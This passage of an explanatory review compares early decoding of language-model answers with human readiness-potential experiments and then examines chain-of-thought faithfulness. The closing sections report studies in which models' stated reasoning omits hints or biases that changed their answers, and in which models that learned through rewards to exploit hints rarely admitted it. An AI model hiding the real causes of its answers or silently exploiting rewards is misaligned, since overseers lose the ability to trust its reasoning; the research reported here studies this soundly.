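Both experiments changed more than the early state. Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token after the prompt, including the answer's own tokens. They concede that the vector may have flipped some answers by acting on them directly, and they take no position on whether steering changes an earlier commitment. Esakkiraja and colleagues also added the vector while the model was processing the prompt, so they may have changed how it understood the request.

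The problem is like testing whether a juror's first impression determines her vote by whispering "guilty" to her throughout the trial and again as she votes. If she votes guilty, the whispering influenced her, but her first impression may have had nothing to do with it.

Cox and colleagues suggest that researchers stop adding the vector before the model begins its final answer. A stricter test would add the vector once, at the last token of the prompt, and then let the model run normally. Any change in the answer would have to come from that one altered state. Adding the vector only where the model writes its answer would show how many answers flip without any change to the early state. If the single early addition did not change the answer, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model can use the question's tokens again at every later step and could recompute whatever the vector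 had changed.

Steering also can't show whether a model normally depends on a direction, only whether a push along it can change the answer. A researcher can test for dependence by removing everything that lies along *w*:

x′ = x − [(x · w) / (w · w)] w.

The new activation has x′ · w = 0, so it favours neither yes nor no on the probe. If the model still gives the same answers, it must reach them another way.

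A signal can predict a model's answers very well even when steering with it has little effect. In GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, steering flipped hardly any more answers than the perpendicular vectors did, even on Anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. They suggest that the model's answers depend more on the reasoning it writes than on its state before it starts writing.

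Another possible reason is the model's design. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought mixture-of-experts models needed a different technique. The two models they did steer were also reasoning models, so training a model to reason doesn't alone prevent steering.

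### Overriding the early answer with text

Researchers can also leave the early state alone and change the reasoning that follows. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers and had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning, such as adding a "not", so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. They then had the model answer after the edited reasoning.

On Anachronisms, the misleading reasoning changed 52% to 78% of the answers, depending on the model. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis had changed only 2% to 14%. So the models often followed misleading reasoning even though they did not need reasoning to answer correctly. On Social Chemistry, the misleading reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of the answers.

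The probes predicted the answers almost perfectly on both tasks, so a probe's accuracy does not measure how firmly a model holds an answer. Part of the difference between the tasks may come from the edits, since a false claim about when something was invented may be more persuasive than a false claim about good manners. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it. An early state can therefore influence the answer without committing the model to it.

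### Swapping one activation for another

Han and colleagues tried to intervene at single positions in the reasoning. They first steered Qwen3.5-4B along the direction their probe was most sensitive to. To check that the method worked, they applied it just before the model wrote its final answer and pushed towards a different candidate. None of the 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

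They then replaced whole activations. For example, if the reasoning on a puzzle mentioned Birch in one place and Cedar in another, they replaced the layer-20 activation just before "Birch" with the one from just before "Cedar" and let the model continue. They did this in 397 puzzles, with several controls.

| Replacement activation | Next candidate is Cedar | Next candidate is still Birch |
|---|---|---|
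| None | 0% | 99.8% |
| From just before "Cedar" | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position in the same reasoning | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| From another mention of Birch (162 puzzles) | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of matching size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The swap strongly and specifically affected the next candidate but had almost no effect on the final answer, which changed in 0.5% of puzzles with a swap and 0.3% without one. That difference is about one puzzle in 397.

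The effect on the next candidate is expected, since the activation just before a name has to help produce it. The result for the final answer is more interesting because it shows that controlling which candidate a model mentions next need not determine its conclusion. A model can name Cedar too early, eliminate it for breaking a rule, and still reach the right answer.

Han and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. They had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as no effect, and the swap left every other activation in place, so the model could still solve the puzzle from the question and the rest of its reasoning. The result also doesn't show what caused the flips in the steering experiments, where the steering continued through the whole response.

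### Stopping a movement in time

Researchers cannot add a vector to a person's brain activity, but they can detect an early signal as it happens and try to interrupt what follows. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2016), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, did this in a game between a person and a computer. While a light was green, participants could press a button with their foot whenever they liked, but they had to stop if it turned red. They earned points if they pressed before the light turned red.

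In the first phase, the light changed at random times, and the researchers used the EEG recordings to train a classifier to recognize a readiness potential. In the next phase, the classifier read the EEG live and turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. In the last phase, the researchers told participants that the computer was predicting their movements and asked them to be unpredictable.

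People could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun if the red light came at least about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. If the light came later, they could not avoid moving. The readiness potential usually begins well before that point, so its onset does not mean that a person is committed to moving.

A single trial can't show that someone vetoed a movement. A person who stays still after the red light may have been about to move, or the classifier may have raised a false alarm, which should be common if the noise account of the readiness potential is right. The evidence comes from when movements start across many trials. If the light had no effect, some movements would still start 300 or 500 milliseconds after it came on.

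The limit of 200 milliseconds is an average. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which describes the experiment, says that the point of no return probably varies between trials and may be impossible to identify in any single trial. The limit also includes the time a person needs to see the light and react, so the motor system itself may remain stoppable for longer. According to *Probing for intentions*, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett used a different kind of interruption and put the limit at about 130 milliseconds.

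These times are close to the 150 milliseconds at which Schurger and colleagues place the threshold crossing in their model, which fits their suggestion that the neural decision comes at the end of the drift. But Schultze-Kraft and colleagues changed the light, not the readiness potential, and a process that can be interrupted can still be a cause. So the experiment can't show whether the drift helps to produce the movements that people don't cancel.

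It also can't establish the conscious veto that Libet proposed, because the participants were responding to an external signal. Lavazza points out that neural activity also precedes a person's own decision to hold back. If early activity is evidence against a conscious decision to move, the same reasoning applies to a decision to hold back.

### Stimulating the brain

Surgeons can also use electrodes in or on a patient's brain to activate a small region. This is closer to steering a model because it changes the brain activity itself.

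Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional organization of human supplementary motor cortex studied by electrical stimulation*, stimulated the supplementary motor area in 13 patients with severe epilepsy who were being assessed for surgery. They used electrode grids on the inner surfaces of the brain's two hemispheres and kept the current below the level that sets off seizure-like activity. They found that different parts of the area corresponded to different parts of the body.

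Stimulation could also produce a strong urge to move. National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* reports that the urges felt irrepressible and beyond the patients' own will. With more current, the patients moved. Activity in this region, where the early part of the readiness potential is strongest, can therefore cause both an urge and a movement. But an electric current is far stronger and more abrupt than the readiness potential's slow drift of a few microvolts, so the experiment can't show that the drift has the same effect.

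In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated two other regions in seven patients during awake brain surgery. Stimulating the lower part of the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. On the left side, it made them want to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had made these movements, although muscle recordings showed no activity.

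Stimulating the premotor region, which is further forward, made the patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved. A person can therefore feel an intention and even a movement when no movement occurs, and can move without noticing it. This counts against treating the felt intention and the start of a movement as a single event with a single cause.

The results come from very few people, all with a brain disease. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one of Desmurget and colleagues' patients had a tumour close to the stimulated site, and that the tumour may have caused the surrounding cortex to reorganize. In that paper's experiment, magnetic stimulation through the skull over a nearby parietal area produced no sensation of movement. This is not a failed replication, because most of the earlier sites were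 further to the side and the stimulation lasted half a second instead of four.

### What each field can change

Researchers have much finer control over a model than over a brain, as the available interventions show.

| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the early signal | Add to, remove from or replace any activation at a chosen layer and token | Stimulate a small region, mainly in surgical patients |
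| Changing what follows | Cut, edit or replace the reasoning | Give a stop signal |
| Repeating the same case | Same prompt, starting state and random draws | Similar trials, but never the same brain state |
| Control for disturbance | An equally large push in another direction | Stimulation of another region |

Of the advantages of studying models, the ability to repeat a case exactly matters most for causation. If researchers run a model twice with the same prompt and the same random draws, and change only one activation in the second run, any difference in the answer must come from that change. Researchers studying people have to compare averages over trials that differ in many other ways.

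Steering provides good evidence that some directions found in models before the reasoning can change the final choice, since equally large pushes elsewhere do much less. But the pushes were larger than the natural differences and continued after the early state had passed. Kudo and colleagues came closer to the required test with arithmetic problems, where changing stored intermediate values affected the final answer. For judgements about plausibility or decisions about tools, the state before the reasoning may still have little influence of its own.

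Stimulation experiments in people show that activity in motor and parietal regions can cause urges, felt intentions and movements. The veto experiment shows that people can still stop after the readiness potential has started. Neither kind of experiment changed the signal that predicts which button a person will choose. An electrode drives the neurons around it roughly together, while the left and right choices in the fMRI studies differed only in a fine pattern of activity. An experiment comparable to steering would have to impose the pattern for left on the frontopolar cortex several seconds before the choice, then count how often the person pressed left.

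## Reports of the moment of decision in people and in models

In the human experiments, a signal counts as early if it comes before the decision, which researchers date by asking people when they decided. If people name a time that is too late, a signal that seems to precede the decision may follow it. For language models, researchers instead compare the signal with the first word of the chain of thought, whose position they know exactly. But the model's answer may become fixed before that word, after it or not at all.

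### How people report when they decided

The students in Libet's experiment used two methods to report when they felt the urge to move. In one, they remembered where the spot of light had been when they felt the urge and gave its position after the movement. In the other, the spot reappeared at a random position, and they said whether the urge had come before, after or at that point. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two methods gave much the same results. Both methods required the students to notice a feeling, match it to a moving spot and remember the position until the trial ended.

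Triggiani and colleagues distinguish several times that such an experiment can confuse:

- The brain state that amounts to an intention begins. Libet put this 550 milliseconds before the movement.
- The person becomes conscious of the intention. Libet put this 150 milliseconds before the movement.
- The person later names a time for it, which averaged 200 milliseconds before the movement.
- The person gives this report a few seconds after the movement.

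Researchers can't observe when a person becomes conscious of an intention. Libet's figure of 150 milliseconds before movement is based on the times students reported, corrected because they had also reported the time of a skin stimulus about 50 milliseconds too early.

The adjustment may be unreliable. Triggiani and colleagues describe a 2018 replication of the whole experiment in which people placed their urges about 105 milliseconds later than Libet's students had, and the skin stimulus about 193 milliseconds later. They placed the stimulus roughly 140 milliseconds after it occurred, and correcting for that error moves their average urge from about 95 milliseconds before the movement to about 240. The replication team suspected that participants had too little training with the skin stimulus.

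Average reported times also vary widely between laboratories, from 74 milliseconds before the movement in one experiment to about 355 in Haggard and Eimer's. The wording of the instructions may explain some of this variation. In the meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues, the gap between the reported intention and the reported movement was 28 milliseconds wider when the instructions used "urge" instead of "intention".

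The choice of word also affects what the report is about. Someone can want to go to two parties in different cities on the same evening, but forming an intention means settling on one. Libet's students usually described their experience as "wanting" or an "urge", so they may have been timing a feeling they could still ignore.

### Changing the reported time after the movement

In the first experiment of *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act* (Banks and Isham, 2009), a beep sounded 5 to 60 milliseconds after each response, which made the movement seem later than it was. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, people placed the decision after their muscles had become active, so they can't have been reporting the event that started the movement.

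In the second experiment, people watched their own hand, sometimes with a video delay of 120 milliseconds. With the delay, they reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than without it.

A beep or a delayed picture can't change when an earlier decision took place, so people must work out the time of the decision at least partly from the movement. Banks and Isham conclude that people mostly infer this time, and that perceiving an earlier brain event has at most a small influence on what they report.

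The video result alone doesn't support quite so strong a conclusion. If people had relied only on seeing their hand, their reports would have shifted by the full 120 milliseconds, but the actual shift was 37% of that. Feeling the hand move could explain the smaller shift, but so could a real memory of deciding.

Shifts of this size are too small to close the gap of about 350 milliseconds Libet found, but they cause a different problem for his argument. If people estimate when they decided by working backwards from the movement, the gap between the readiness potential and the report doesn't measure the gap between the readiness potential and the decision.

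### Interrupting people before they act

Researchers can interrupt people before they move, which avoids relying on a clock or on people's memory of when they decided. Matsuhashi and Hallett (2008), in *The timing of the conscious intention to move*, played tones at random moments while people made spontaneous movements. Participants had to cancel the movement if they were already intending to move when a tone sounded, and ignore the tone if they were not.

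The method dates the intention from the movements people cancel. People cancel when they hear a tone while intending to move, so tones are rare in the last second or two before completed movements, where they would otherwise follow the random schedule. The start of this gap is the earliest point at which people recognize an intention. Matsuhashi and Hallett put it about 1.42 seconds before the movement, far earlier than Libet's 0.2 seconds.

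They explain the difference with two thresholds. Once preparation passes the lower one, a person has a latent awareness of intending to move, but notices it only if something draws attention to it. Once preparation passes the higher one, the person notices the intention without prompting. A driver on a familiar route may not be thinking about the next left turn, but if a passenger asks, she can say at once that she is about to turn.

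Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, compared the tone and clock methods in the same twelve people. In the tone version, participants looked at photographs of landscapes and pressed a button with either thumb when they wanted the next one. The average time of intention was 2.17 seconds before the press when measured with tones and 0.145 seconds before it when measured with the clock. All twelve people had an earlier time with the tones, by at least three quarters of a second.

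With the tones, the intention began at about the same time as the readiness potential, so the gap that Libet found disappeared. However, the experiment had only twelve participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the two.

The tone that interrupts participants may also create the intention it is meant to detect. Half of the participants found it hard to judge whether they had been intending to press, and three said that the tone sometimes made them feel an intention. Verbaarschot and colleagues reply that participants ignored tones that came well before the movement, so a tone doesn't always produce an intention. It could still prompt one in someone who was already close to forming it.

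The judgement also takes time. If people need 300 milliseconds to decide whether they were intending to move, an intention that forms during that time counts as present at the tone, and the estimate is 300 milliseconds too early. This delay explains only a small part of the two-second difference between the methods.

### The readiness potential and awareness of preparing

If latent awareness begins with the readiness potential, the potential should appear before tones that sound while people are preparing to move, but not before other tones. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues reported this pattern in 2019. But the researchers had told participants to move immediately if they were already preparing to move when the tone sounded. A movement after the tone could therefore mean either that the person was reporting that they had been preparing, or that it was too late to stop the movement.

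Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, in *Probing for intentions*, separated these cases. They asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked, but to stop all movement if they heard a tone. One second after the tone, an on-screen question asked whether they had been preparing to move. The researchers counted a key press within 200 milliseconds of the tone as a failure to stop.

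| After the tone | Average share of trials with a tone | Voltage before the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Student said yes, preparing | 26.9% | Slight negative drift |
| Student said no, not preparing | 40.4% | Slight negative drift |
| Student was unsure | 8.7% | Left out of the analysis |
| Student failed to stop | 24.1% | Clear readiness potential |

The EEG analysis covered the 20 students who showed a readiness potential before ordinary key presses. In the last quarter-second before the tone, the voltage was about the same whether they then said yes or no. The Bayes factor was 0.091, which means the data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. When the researchers grouped the trials where students failed to stop with the yes trials, a readiness potential appeared. This probably explains the 2019 result. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues also found no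 difference in a 2023 experiment that dealt with the same problem.

The students were not just guessing, since they were more likely to say yes the longer a trial had gone on. Gavenas and colleagues therefore simulated several ways of producing the answers. If students based their answers on how close their motor activity was to the threshold when the tone sounded, the noise model predicted a larger build-up before yes answers, which the data did not show. The model fitted much better if students based their answers on whether the activity rose or fell in the 200 milliseconds after the tone. In a noisy process, the next change depends only weakly on earlier ones, so the voltage before the tone would look nearly the same for both answers.

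On that account, a student who says "yes, I was preparing" is relying on activity that came after the tone. The account predicts a difference in EEG slope after the tone. The EEG showed no such difference, but a large brain response to the tone may have hidden it.

Gavenas and colleagues think it more likely that the answers depend on a different brain signal, and suggest the beta rhythm over the motor cortex, which weakens before movements. Its lower frequencies (12 to 20 cycles per second) were weaker before yes answers than before no answers (p = 0.004). But the Bayes factor for this difference was 0.71, which is inconclusive and slightly favours no difference.

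The results are evidence against treating the start of the readiness potential as the start of a reportable intention. An older experiment by Keller and Heckhausen, which Triggiani and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. Eight people counted down by threes from 3,521 while the researchers watched for small hand movements. A readiness potential preceded even the movements people made without being aware of them, though it was smaller than the one before conscious movements.

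### Asking which word comes next

A person who presses a key at an arbitrary moment has very little to report. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, 2026) used a task in which the next action has definite content. Touch-typists had one minute to type as many words as they could from a category, such as animals. During some pauses between words, a tone sounded and the question "Were you about to type your next word?" appeared. If they said yes, they had to type the word or answer that they didn't know or had forgotten.

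The tone interrupted the typing, so nobody could observe when the next word would have come. The researchers estimated it from each person's usual pauses, which grew longer over the minute. They then fitted a curve for the probability of a yes,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁r))),

where *r* is the time of the tone relative to the expected start of the word. It is negative when the tone comes first. The probability is 50% when r = −b₀/b₁, and the researchers took this point as the time of the intention. With b₀ = 1.1 and b₁ = 1 per second, for example, it would be 1.1 seconds before the word. But the curve would still be at 27% a second earlier and 75% when the word was due, so the 50% point need not be a moment at which anything suddenly happens.

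The average estimate was 1.08 seconds before the word in the first experiment, with 23 people (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.77), and 1.30 seconds in the second, with 28. When Huang and colleagues used simulations to correct for bias in their method, the averages moved to about 1.9 and 1.8 seconds. The exact times are therefore uncertain, but people could often report an intention well before they would have acted on it.

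The second experiment also recorded EEG, with usable data from 26 people. A negative drift like the readiness potential was stronger in the second before tones to which people answered yes (p = 0.006, one-sided). The researchers could also tell from the word which hand would have typed its first letter. Before the tone, activity had begun to shift towards the side of the brain opposite that hand (p = 0.03, one-sided). This evidence is weaker, because the result was no longer significant when they repeated the analysis in 20 people with a different reference for the voltages.

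The stronger drift before yes answers seems to conflict with the result of Gavenas and colleagues, possibly because the typing experiment removed fewer trials in which people were just about to act. It excluded only the roughly 2.4% of responses that were neither yes nor no, and many of these seem to have been words that people had already started to type. In the key-press experiment, students failed to stop after about a quarter of the tones. If some typists answered yes when they were about to type, their trials could have produced the stronger drift.

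The tasks also differ in what a yes means. A typist can say yes because a word has come to mind, before preparing any finger movement. The drift was strongest further forward on the head than the usual readiness potential, so it may partly reflect the search for a word. It was also larger than the drift before uninterrupted typing, although tones at scattered moments should have blurred and shrunk it.

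Huang and colleagues argue that people can't have invented these intentions to explain an action, because they had not yet acted. This is a good objection to the view that people always infer their intentions after acting. But someone close to finding a word could find it while reading the question, and then report that she had been about to type it.

### What could count as a model's report

The simplest candidate for a model's reported moment of decision is the first mention of the answer in its chain of thought. Anyone can find this without interfering with the model, but the model may mention an answer and then reject it. A better measure is the point where the text first favours the answer, which Boppana and colleagues located with an outside reader.

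Naming an answer in the text can also affect the choice, unlike reporting a time on a clock. Libet's students gave their reports after the movement, too late to influence it. When a model writes "so it must be Oak", those words become part of the input for everything that follows. Garcia's models mostly copied a stated answer even when the steps above it had changed, so writing an answer down can help settle the choice.

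Forced answering provides another candidate for the moment of decision. It shows which answer a model would give at a chosen point, even if the text has not yet named one. This is evidence about the state of the choice, but it isn't a report that the model has decided. Similarly, a person who has to name a capital city immediately will give an answer whether she knows it or is guessing.

The closest equivalent to the question in the typing experiment is to ask the model whether it has settled on an answer and, if so, which one. The reply, a statement about the model's own state, could easily be false. Human writing contains many examples of people saying they have made up their minds, so a model trained on it can produce such a sentence whether or not it has settled on an answer.

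Researchers could check these statements by resampling. Suppose they interrupt a model halfway through its reasoning to ask whether it has chosen an answer, and it replies that it has settled on B. They then remove the question and reply, and sample 100 continuations from the same point. If 99 end in B, the reply was accurate. If only 60 do, the model was leaning towards B but had not settled on it. If the model replies that it is undecided and 99 continuations still end in B, it had an answer that it did not report.

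### Interrupting a person and interrupting a model

In both the tone experiments and forced answering, researchers interrupt a process before it finishes and ask for its result so far. Either method can produce the result it is meant to measure, because a tone may trigger an intention and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" may lead a model to work out an answer.

Researchers can measure this effect in a model by saving its state, asking the question, then returning to the saved state and letting the model continue without the question. They can't return a person's brain to its state before the tone. When a student in the key-press experiment said that she had not been preparing, nobody could find out whether she would have pressed the key a tenth of a second later if the tone had not sounded.

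Interrupting a person also samples some moments more often than others. In the key-press experiment, a late tone sounded only if the student had not yet moved. In the typing experiment, tones were more likely to fall in long pauses, which may involve a harder search for the next word. A researcher can interrupt a model's finished chain of thought after every sentence, so the chain's length doesn't determine which points get tested.

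The instructions also differ. A person can answer "no, I wasn't about to", while forced answering normally makes a model choose one of the options. The model's probabilities show how strongly it favours that option, but a probability of 90% is not a statement that it has decided. Adding "undecided" as an option would make the two methods more alike, though the model might then choose it out of general caution.

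### Testing what a model says about its own state

A model's correct statement about its internal state isn't enough to show introspection, because the model might have guessed it from the text. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the state without changing the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for a known concept to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought.

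Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective setting. It had to report the injection before the concept appeared in its own text, so it could not have inferred the answer by rereading that text. The ability was unreliable, and the experiment tested reports of injected vectors rather than natural decisions.

In another experiment, closer to the question of intentions, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for that word to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it.

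Banks and Isham changed people's reports by altering what happened after the decision, whereas Lindsey changed a model's report by altering an earlier internal state while keeping the visible text the same. The model's report therefore depended at least partly on that earlier state. But the model also invented reasons, which shows that an internal state can influence a model even when the model describes that state's origin wrongly.

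### What "pre-conscious" could mean for a model

In the human experiments, "pre-conscious" normally means "before the moment when the person reports having become aware". Researchers treat the report as evidence of an experience because people generally know what they are experiencing, even if they misjudge when it began. Nobody has established that a language model's reports are evidence of experience. A model's state can be reportable, meaning that the model can describe it correctly and that changing the state changes the description, without the model being conscious of anything.

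A more useful question is whether a probe can read an answer before the model can report it. Many of the answers that probes find before the reasoning begins are ones the model could already report. On the Anachronisms task, Cox and colleagues' models usually gave the same answer when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning. They could state the answer as soon as the prompt called for it, and had not written it earlier because the prompt told them to reason first. A forced answer can't show whether they could also have said truthfully that they had already settled on it.

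The button experiments are open to the same doubt because Soon et al. and Bode et al. collected reports only after each press. Those reports give the time at which participants noticed a decision without being prompted. Neither team interrupted participants several seconds before the press to ask which button they were going to choose. Some participants might have been able to answer. If so, the early brain signal came before their spontaneous report but not before their latent awareness of the decision.

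The tone experiments don't show that such awareness reaches back seven seconds. The earliest average for any of Verbaarschot and colleagues' participants was about 3.2 seconds before the press, and the experiments tested whether people were intending to press, not which button they had in mind. To test whether awareness of the choice begins that early, researchers would have to interrupt people at random during the button task, ask them to name a button or say that they had not chosen one, and compare their answers with the decoder's predictions from the same moment.

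## What early decoding implies about stated reasoning

Researchers often cite early decoding as evidence that a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, on which reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Reasoning can mislead a reader in at least four ways, and each can occur without the others:

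- The answer was fixed beforehand. Asked whether 51 is prime, a model writes that it remembers 51 isn't prime and adds that 3 × 17 = 51. It had the answer before the first word, but it hides nothing, names the real source and makes no false claim.
- The text hides the model's confidence. A model works out a product in its second sentence and sees that it matches option C. It then discusses the other options for a page as if they were still open. The calculation really produced the answer and every statement is true, but a reader would think the model was undecided.
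- The text omits the real cause. A prompt mentions that a professor favours option B. The model finds the arguments for A and B almost equal, and the professor's opinion tips the balance. The model reports its growing preference for B accurately, without mentioning the professor.
- The text contains false steps. A model works out 17 × 6 as 112, uses that number and gets a wrong result. The text shows exactly how it went wrong.

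In the last case, the reasoning is incorrect but faithful. A false step is evidence of unfaithfulness only if the model didn't rely on it.

A probe applied before the reasoning helps show whether the answer was already fixed. Comparing a probe's output with the text, as Boppana and colleagues did, can reveal hidden confidence, which is confidence the text doesn't express. Neither method can show that the text omits a cause of the answer or that a step is false. Boppana and colleagues relate hidden confidence to the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers normally cooperate by telling listeners what they need to know. Developers train reasoning models to do this only indirectly, if at all.

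### From a decodable answer to unfaithful reasoning

The argument from early decoding to unfaithfulness runs as follows:

1. A probe can predict the model's answer before the model writes any reasoning.
2. The model has therefore already formed a preference for that answer.
3. The preference is fixed, so the reasoning can't change it.
4. The reasoning therefore plays no part in producing the answer.
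5. Reasoning that plays no part in producing an answer can't truthfully explain it.
6. The stated reasoning is therefore unfaithful.

Premise 1 is true only for some tasks. Probes were almost perfect on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry but much weaker on multi-step arithmetic.

Premise 2 doesn't follow from early decoding, because the question may determine the answer and a probe can use information from the question. A model may also fail to use information that a probe can read. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested Gemma 2 9B on a bracket-matching task. Their probes identified how many brackets were still open with 82% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems. This is a warning about probes in general, since these probes read a quantity needed for the answer rather than the model's own answer.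 Premise 2 has stronger support where steering along a probe's direction changes the answer.

Premise 3 is the weakest, because a model can revise a strong early preference. On Anachronisms, a probe could predict the model's answers almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning overturned most of them. When an answer survives the model's normal reasoning, it may be only because that reasoning contained no reason to change it.

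Premise 4 doesn't account for reasoning that checks an answer already reached. Suppose an accountant adds up a column in her head, gets £4,310, and then adds it up again on paper. She had the total before the second calculation, but she would have looked for a mistake if it had come to £4,130. A model's stated reasoning can check its answer in the same way. Removing the reasoning would not reveal this, because a check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher would have to make the check disagree with the answer and see whether the model responds to the mismatch.

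One objection to premise 5 is that a justification given after a decision can still state the true grounds for it. A doctor may recognize chickenpox at a glance and then point out the blisters to a student. If she recognized the disease by its blisters, her explanation is accurate. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, but see no strong reason to expect it to be, since such reasoning doesn't affect the answer.

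Researchers could test whether a stated reason influenced an answer by changing the question. Suppose a probe could predict a model's answer to the earlier question about Iwo Jima before the model generated its explanation that the iPhone is out of place. If replacing the iPhone with a radio changes the answer, the iPhone probably influenced the original answer. If the output still reports an anachronism, something else was influencing the answer.

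Early decoding therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a model often doesn't need its written reasoning to answer an easy question. To find out whether the reasoning is a false account, researchers have to change the reasoning or its possible causes.

### Removing and replacing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues ran several such tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The tasks ranked in almost the same order.

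A model can rely heavily on its reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves its accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic test, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, but the model's answers depended on the reasoning more there than in any other test except AQuA. Larger models also relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues describe this as less faithful reasoning in larger models, but the measure shows only that larger models could more often reach the same answer without reasoning.

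Cox and colleagues' ellipsis and misleading-reasoning tests, described earlier, separate needing the reasoning from being able to override the answer. With 50 correct answers per model and task, the averages over the five models were:

| Task | Answers changed after an ellipsis | Answers changed after misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| Logical Deduction | 6.4% | 32.4% |
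| Anachronisms | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Sports Understanding | 24.0% | 35.6% |

The ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues treat this as the direct evidence that the answer usually forms before the reasoning.

Both exceptions were on Sports Understanding, where the ellipsis changed 32% of the smallest Qwen model's answers and 52% of the larger Gemma model's. Missing reasoning alone can't explain the Gemma result. That model answered 77.8% of the questions correctly when prompted to answer without reasoning, and 89.0% with reasoning. Even if it could answer every question it missed by using reasoning, only about a quarter of its correct answers would have changed. Either the ellipsis itself disrupted the model's answers, or the 50 questions were unusual.

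Replacement tests have a different weakness, because a model may copy the stated answer instead of following the reasoning. Garcia gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong stated answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, one with 14 billion did so in 30%, and one with 32 billion in about 1%. Cox and colleagues avoided this problem by never stating the implied answer in their edited reasoning.

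Ye and colleagues measured confidence as well as changed answers. They corrupted one step, removed everything after it, and compared the model's margin for the correct answer, *m*, with its margin after the intact reasoning:

loss = 100 × (m(intact) − m(corrupted)) / |m(intact)|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. On a logical deduction test, the average loss was 84.3% for a Llama model and 20.6% for a DeepSeek model. For Gemma it was −52.5%, so the margin grew after the corruption, although Gemma got 99% of the questions right with its reasoning intact. The corrupted versions were shorter, which may have helped Gemma. Still, the differences between models show that the task alone doesn't determine whether a model depends on its reasoning.

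The researcher writing as nostalgebraist argued in a 2024 essay, *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, that people read too much into such results. Cox and colleagues draw on the essay to describe a model that can answer a simple question immediately but finds a mistake in its reasoning. Suppose the model knows that 7 × 8 is 56, but a researcher has written 54 in its reasoning. The model counts as unfaithful if it ignores that reasoning and answers 56, even though 56 is correct and most users would prefer it to the faithful answer, 54.

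This is a good reason not to treat every ignored mistake as a defect, but it doesn't excuse reasoning that leaves out what influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) reports that nostalgebraist also argued that other methods of explaining models have similar faithfulness problems and produce less expressive explanations. Even if that makes written reasoning the best explanation available, it may still be inaccurate.

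### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biases to prompts and checked whether the models mentioned them in their reasoning. In one test, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their reasoning gave other arguments for the choice. Across the biases tested, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

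Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the idea to models trained to reason. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer and information hidden in the question's formatting. They counted how often the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer. Models that learned to exploit hints through training with rewards mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

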